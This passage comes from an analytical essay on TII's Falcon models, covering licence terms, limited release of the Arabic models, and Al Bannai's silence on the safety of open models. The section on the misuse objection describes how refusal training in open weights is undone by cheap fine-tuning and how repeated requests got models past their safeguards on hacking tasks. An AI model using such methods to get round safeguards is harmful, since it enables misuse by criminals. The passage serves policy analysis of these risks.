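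TII describes the licence as "permissive" and "based on Apache 2.0". The second description is accurate, since much of the wording is the same, but readers would be wrong to infer that all the same freedoms apply. Users do keep the most valuable rights in Apache 2.0. They can modify the model, sell products built on it and use the relevant patents, all without paying. This is generous compared with the research-only terms of Meta's first LLaMA. "Permissive" is harder to justify, because the licence lets its owner add to the list of forbidden uses.

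### The Arabic models

Since May 2025 there has been a more basic problem, which is whether people can download some of the models at all.

TII launched Falcon Arabic alongside Falcon-H1. In a statement carried by Bernama's *TII unveils Falcon Arabic, Falcon-H1 to advance AI performance and accessibility* (2025), it said that all Falcon models were open source under the TII Falcon License and available through Hugging Face and its own website. The same week, Middle East AI News reported that Falcon Arabic was not available for download and that TII might release it later under a special licence. This report is more convincing because it distinguished Falcon Arabic from Falcon-H1, which people could download, whereas TII's claim was a general sentence at the end of a press release.

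The same thing happened with Falcon-H1 Arabic in January 2026. TII's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026) described the models as "available for use", which could mean only through a chat page. TII's product page, *Falcon-H1-Arabic*, calls the family a "leading global open-source AI model" without naming a licence. Middle East AI News' *TII announces new Arabic AI model family* reported that TII had not yet announced one.

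Without the weights, outsiders also can't properly check how good the models are. Based on tests it ran itself, TII said both Arabic releases led the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, but Middle East AI News noted at each launch that the models were not on the live ranking.

The position in late 2026 is harder to establish. In August, TII's *Falcon Perception* page on Hugging Face listed the institute's collections there, including Falcon-H1, Falcon-H1R and Falcon-Arabic but none named Falcon-H1-Arabic. TII gives most of its model families a collection, so this suggests that it had not released the weights of the newer Arabic models. The Falcon-Arabic collection doesn't show that people can download the older model, because Middle East AI News linked to a Hugging Face page for that model in May 2025, when people could not download it.

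TII's website is less helpful because its homepage, in November 2026, gave no download terms for either Arabic family or even for Falcon-H1, which anyone can download. *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) introduced the model of that name on Hugging Face on 6 October, and Al Bayan named TII's chat service as the way to use it. So the public probably cannot download Falcon-H1 Arabic or Falcon-Emirati, and it is unclear whether they can download Falcon Arabic.

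People who can use a model only through TII's own services give up most of what Al Bannai says openness provides. Under the November 2025 terms for its Falcon mobile app, for example, TII owns the rights to everything the app produces, although users may use the answers. Users may not exploit the app commercially or use it to build a competing service. TII may also use what they type to improve its models, depending on their privacy settings. These terms are ordinary for a closed product, but a year earlier Al Bannai had warned that the owner of a closed model controls "the data you give it".

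Arabic speakers can download Falcon-H1, which supports Arabic among its 18 languages. But TII built the specialised models because it thought it could do better, particularly with dialects. Al Bannai did not explain in his quoted remarks at the three launches why these models should be different. The reason may be commercial. There are many good free models in English, so TII loses little by giving away another, whereas a strong model of Gulf Arabic has few rivals and AI71 could presumably charge for it. Or TII may not have settled the terms, although by late 2026 it had had about a year and a half to do so for Falcon Arabic.

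### What TII releases besides the weights

TII has also published part of Falcon's training text, an extract of about 600 billion tokens from its RefinedWeb dataset. The OSAI Index calls this "only a small sample". The extract is small compared with the full dataset of about five trillion tokens, but large compared with what Falcon 40B was trained on. According to *Falcon Ascends*, that model's trillion training tokens included 820 billion from RefinedWeb.

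For Falcon-H1, the Index found downloadable weights, a technical report that describes the hardware and the instruction data, and good user documentation, but no training code. Its entry on training data is less reliable because it uses a description of the 2023 models, and TII may have used quite a different mixture two years later.

Abu Dhabi's IFM was much more open with its K2 Horizon models, which it released in September 2026 with their training data and code. Combs (2026) reported in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* that they come in six versions, one of which can run on a watch. If K2 Horizon answers a medical question correctly, a researcher can search the training text for the answer. They could also retrain a small version without some of the text to see what changes. Someone with only Falcon-H1's weights can test the model and study its internal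 calculations, but has to guess what text it was trained on.

The difference would hardly matter to most businesses, which want a model that works and that they can adapt. It matters more to researchers, and to a government that wants to build its own models eventually. It also affects whether a model counts as open source in the strict sense. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition for AI systems requires the training code and detailed information about the data, though not always the data itself. K2 Horizon shows that a research institute in Abu Dhabi can publish a model in full, so TII's more limited releases look like a choice.

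### Has he kept the pledge?

TII has mostly kept the pledge in the loose sense of "open". Falcon 2, Falcon Mamba, Falcon 3, Falcon-H1 and Falcon-H1R all came out after November 2023, and anyone can download them for free. TII also dropped the hosting rule that was in force when Al Bannai spoke. The Arabic models are the exception. He promised to open "our Falcon AI models", without excluding any, but TII launched Falcon Arabic without letting people download it. It has probably still not released Falcon-H1 Arabic or Falcon-Emirati for download.

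Strictly speaking, TII has not kept the pledge. Among the main language models, only Falcon 7B and Falcon 40B have a real open-source licence, and both came out before Al Bannai made the pledge. Every later licence restricts use, except possibly Falcon-H1R's. To fix this, at least for the weights, TII would only have to upload the Arabic models and put the whole family under Apache 2.0, as it did with Falcon 40B six days after releasing it.

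## What has he said about the safety of open models?

Al Bannai has mostly described the dangers of AI in terms of who controls it. A search of his reported interviews, summit remarks and launch statements from 2023 to 2026 found no comments on criminals using open models, safeguards against that, how governments should regulate such models or catastrophic risks. He may have discussed these subjects at an unreported event.

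### His own statements

He came closest to discussing safety on 6 September 2023, at the launch of Falcon 180B. The announcement from the Technology Innovation Institute (2023) quotes him as arguing that no small group should control people's privacy or "the potential impact of AI on humanity". This could refer to large-scale risks, but he named no particular harm, and the impact could equally be good. He added that "we may not have all the answers" and promised to keep contributing to the open source community.

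His other remarks are narrower. In November 2023 he stressed returning control of data to its owners, which AGBI connected to worries about privacy. A year later, at the Open-Source AI Summit in Abu Dhabi, he described the danger of one company controlling both the model and its users' data. In January 2026 he spoke of "responsible AI", but in the longer quotation in IT Brief New Zealand he went on to discuss the region's languages and culture, not safeguards.

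Developers rarely discuss misuse in launch statements, and interviewers may not have asked Al Bannai about it. He was still well placed to have a view, though his silence doesn't show what it is. OpenAI and Google were citing misuse as a reason to keep their models closed when he released Falcon 40B. He had also founded a cybersecurity company and chaired a defence group, and he runs a council that helps shape technology regulation.

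### Hacid and Torr

Hakim Hacid, TII's chief AI researcher, has argued for openness in more detail. He said AI "shouldn't be controlled by a handful of people", as Combs reported in *In Abu Dhabi, proponents of open-source AI development make their case* (2024). He also said that users of an open system know "what's happening on the inside" and where their data goes. He is right about the data if users run the model themselves. His claim about the inside of the system is too strong, because researchers can examine the weights but can so far explain only a small part of how those billions of numbers produce a particular answer.

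Hacid has also argued that open development reduces bias by including more points of view, according to the interview summary in TFiR's *UAE is building an open source GenAI model called Falcon*. He acknowledged that efforts to remove bias could become censorship, and said that developers should share training code and data as well as weights. TII hasn't done this fully for Falcon. Bias is also a separate problem from misuse, because a model that reflects many viewpoints can still help a fraudster.

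Philip Torr, a professor at Oxford, spoke at the 2024 summit about who should own AI. According to The Brandberries' paraphrase, he discussed drawbacks and regulation, then argued that the benefits of open-source AI outweigh the risks in the long term. The paraphrase doesn't include his reasons. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open Source Generative AI* (2024) makes a more limited claim, that developers should responsibly open their models "in the near and medium term". Torr's claim is bolder because models will presumably be much more capable in the long term.

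TII's chief executives have spoken of safety more freely than Al Bannai has. Najwa Aaraj said the summit had driven innovation with "equity and safety at its core", according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. Ray O Johnson, whom Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond* also names as chief executive, called Abu Dhabi's AI research "safe, transparent and sovereign by design". Neither described a specific safeguard in these remarks.

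### The misuse objection

To stop criminals from using a closed model, its owner can train it to refuse harmful requests, run separate programs that screen questions and answers, look for suspicious patterns, and ban accounts. If someone finds a way around these defences, the owner can fix the weakness for every user at once.

Most of this depends on controlling access, as the UK government's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Once the weights are public, a criminal can run the model on a private machine, where its maker can't see how it is used and has no account to ban.

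Refusal training remains in a model's weights when they are released, but it is often easy to undo. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, which adjusts the weights to make refusals more likely. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model on similar requests paired with helpful answers, which makes refusals less likely again. This costs very little compared with training the original model.

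The maker also cannot recall downloaded copies if a release turns out to be a mistake. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a report from a European think tank, describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". It adds that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the change. This matters for Falcon because TII encourages hospitals, ministries and companies to adapt it.

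Recent tests support the objection. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of a leading Chinese open-weight model between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against the protected versions of Claude, Anthropic's closed model. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with open models, but AISI, which doesn't sell models, had a similar result. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of its hacking tasks, AISI's testers repeated the request a few times until it complied.

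### What a use policy can enforce

Most Falcon licences include an acceptable use policy, meant to prevent misuse, that forbids breaking the law and certain kinds of harm. If a company violates the policy, TII can sue it for breach of the licence. A business with customers, assets and a known address has good reason to avoid a lawsuit.

TII would struggle to enforce the policy against an anonymous user. It would have to learn of the misuse, identify the person and show that the text came from Falcon, without any record of what the model produced. Someone planning a fraud is already risking prison, so the threat of a licence dispute adds almost no deterrent. The policy therefore works best on people who are least likely to do serious harm on purpose.

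### Scrutiny and the spread of power

Openness also has some safety benefits. Outside researchers can test an open model without asking its maker for permission, and can publish results the maker would rather keep quiet. AISI notes that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights.

Scrutiny is better at preventing accidents than at preventing deliberate misuse. If researchers find that a Falcon model gives bad medical advice, TII can correct the next version and a responsible hospital will switch to it. But criminals can keep using a model that researchers find is good at writing malicious software, even after TII releases a corrected version.

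The other benefit, and the one Al Bannai cares about, is that open models spread power. NTIA, a US government agency, concluded that they take some market control away from a few large developers, though it also warned of misuse. The risk of misuse doesn't refute this point, because a company or government that controls the only powerful models could abuse them on a large scale, and closing the weights makes that easier.

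### How much risk does Falcon add?

Al Bannai probably says very little about the safety of open models today, because Falcon is weak by current standards. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single scale of ability. The scores below come from Epoch AI's *Falcon 2 11B*, which ranks 257 models. The last column gives results on a test of school-level maths problems.

| Model | Released | Score | Rank | Maths problems solved |
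|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | May 2023 | 104 | 235th | 34% |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 112 | 221st | 54% |
| Falcon 2 11B | May 2024 | 110 | 225th | 54% |
| Best score listed | – | 167 | 1st | 95% |

Falcon 180B is 55 points behind the best model in this list. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in early 2026 the best open models were about 8 points, or four months of progress, behind the best closed ones. The top score has risen since then, with Claude Fable 5.2 reaching 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch sometimes revises its scores, so figures from different dates aren't exactly comparable.

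The newer Falcon models are better for their size, but there is less independent evidence about them. Aigazine, an AI news site, reports that Falcon-H1R scored 16 on another index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of a 12-billion-parameter model from Nvidia and behind an 8-billion-parameter one from Alibaba. That score is respectable for a small model but far below those of the strongest open models.

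Searches found no published test of whether any Falcon model would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. This may be because government institutes concentrate on the most capable models. AISI chose the two open models it tested because they were candidates to lead the field in hacking ability, and no Falcon model has come close to leading it in 2026.

The Technology Innovation Institute's (TII) documentation deals mainly with ordinary errors. In its Hugging Face model card for Falcon 180B, TII warns that this is a "raw, pretrained model" that needs fine-tuning for most uses. Such models have usually had no refusal training, so there would be few safeguards to remove. For Falcon-H1 Arabic, TII warns of bias and invented facts, tells users not to rely on the model alone for medical, legal or financial decisions, and recommends "appropriate guardrails". In its account of the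 training, TII describes making the model more helpful and better at following long conversations, but doesn't mention teaching it to refuse dangerous requests or testing it for misuse.

This warning is reasonable for a company building a customer service tool, but it leaves the safeguards to the user, and a malicious user won't add any. Falcon offers such a user little that stronger free models don't, though the main exception may be fraud or propaganda in Arabic dialects. According to Aletihad, TII designed Falcon-Emirati to understand Emirati vocabulary and idioms, so it could presumably write a more convincing message to an Emirati victim than most of its rivals. If people can use it only through TII's chat service, TII can at least watch for this, though it hasn't given that as a reason for the arrangement.

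Falcon was more competitive when it came out. Epoch AI's *Falcon-180B* ranks it sixth of the 23 models Epoch was tracking at the time, and TII's launch announcement ranked it with the best closed models, just behind GPT-4. The announcement doesn't mention tests for dangerous abilities. The release looks safe in hindsight, since even the best models of 2023 were not very useful for serious attacks, but TII gave the public no evidence that it was safe when it put the weights online.

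### Much stronger open models

The strongest open-weight models of late 2026, however, are months behind the best closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, Barry ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, as the most capable open model at hacking, with a score that matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The gap is smaller across general abilities. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier.

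Attackers could use these abilities. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. The model succeeded against six versions, at about $1,000 each. The earlier GLM-5.2 completed roughly a third of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack on a company network before it stalled. The whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real network would probably be harder to attack.

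The case for releasing a modest model doesn't necessarily apply to a highly capable one. A modest model can offer privacy, local adaptation and national reputation, and it is unlikely to do much damage even if its maker has misjudged it. Misjudging a highly capable model could do serious harm, and its release is just as permanent. Keeping such a model closed for a while can also give defenders time to prepare. Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and Fasano and colleagues say trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before comparable models spread. Holding back Falcon 2 for five months would have brought almost no such benefit.

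CFG therefore proposes that developers release a model more openly the safer they can show it to be. Small Falcon models would remain free to download, but developers would need much more evidence of safety to release a model like GLM-5.3 openly.

Al Bannai's argument about control also becomes stronger as models improve, because it matters more who owns a very capable system. And strong open models have so far done less harm than some people feared. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who favours open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked. After a wave of serious software vulnerabilities that some called "Black October", Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but wrote that he was "nervous about it". He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. One attack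 on Firefox, for example, works only if the victim visits the attacker's website.

The case for opening very strong models depends on weighing the risk of misuse against the risk of concentrated power, and Al Bannai has publicly discussed only concentrated power. He doesn't seem to have named a level of ability above which TII would keep a model closed, and his 2023 pledge to keep opening Falcon has no such condition. He did plan to keep models trained on private data proprietary, but TIME's 2024 profile presents his reasons as commercial. The profile mentions no safety test that his planned rival to GPT-4o would have to pass before release.
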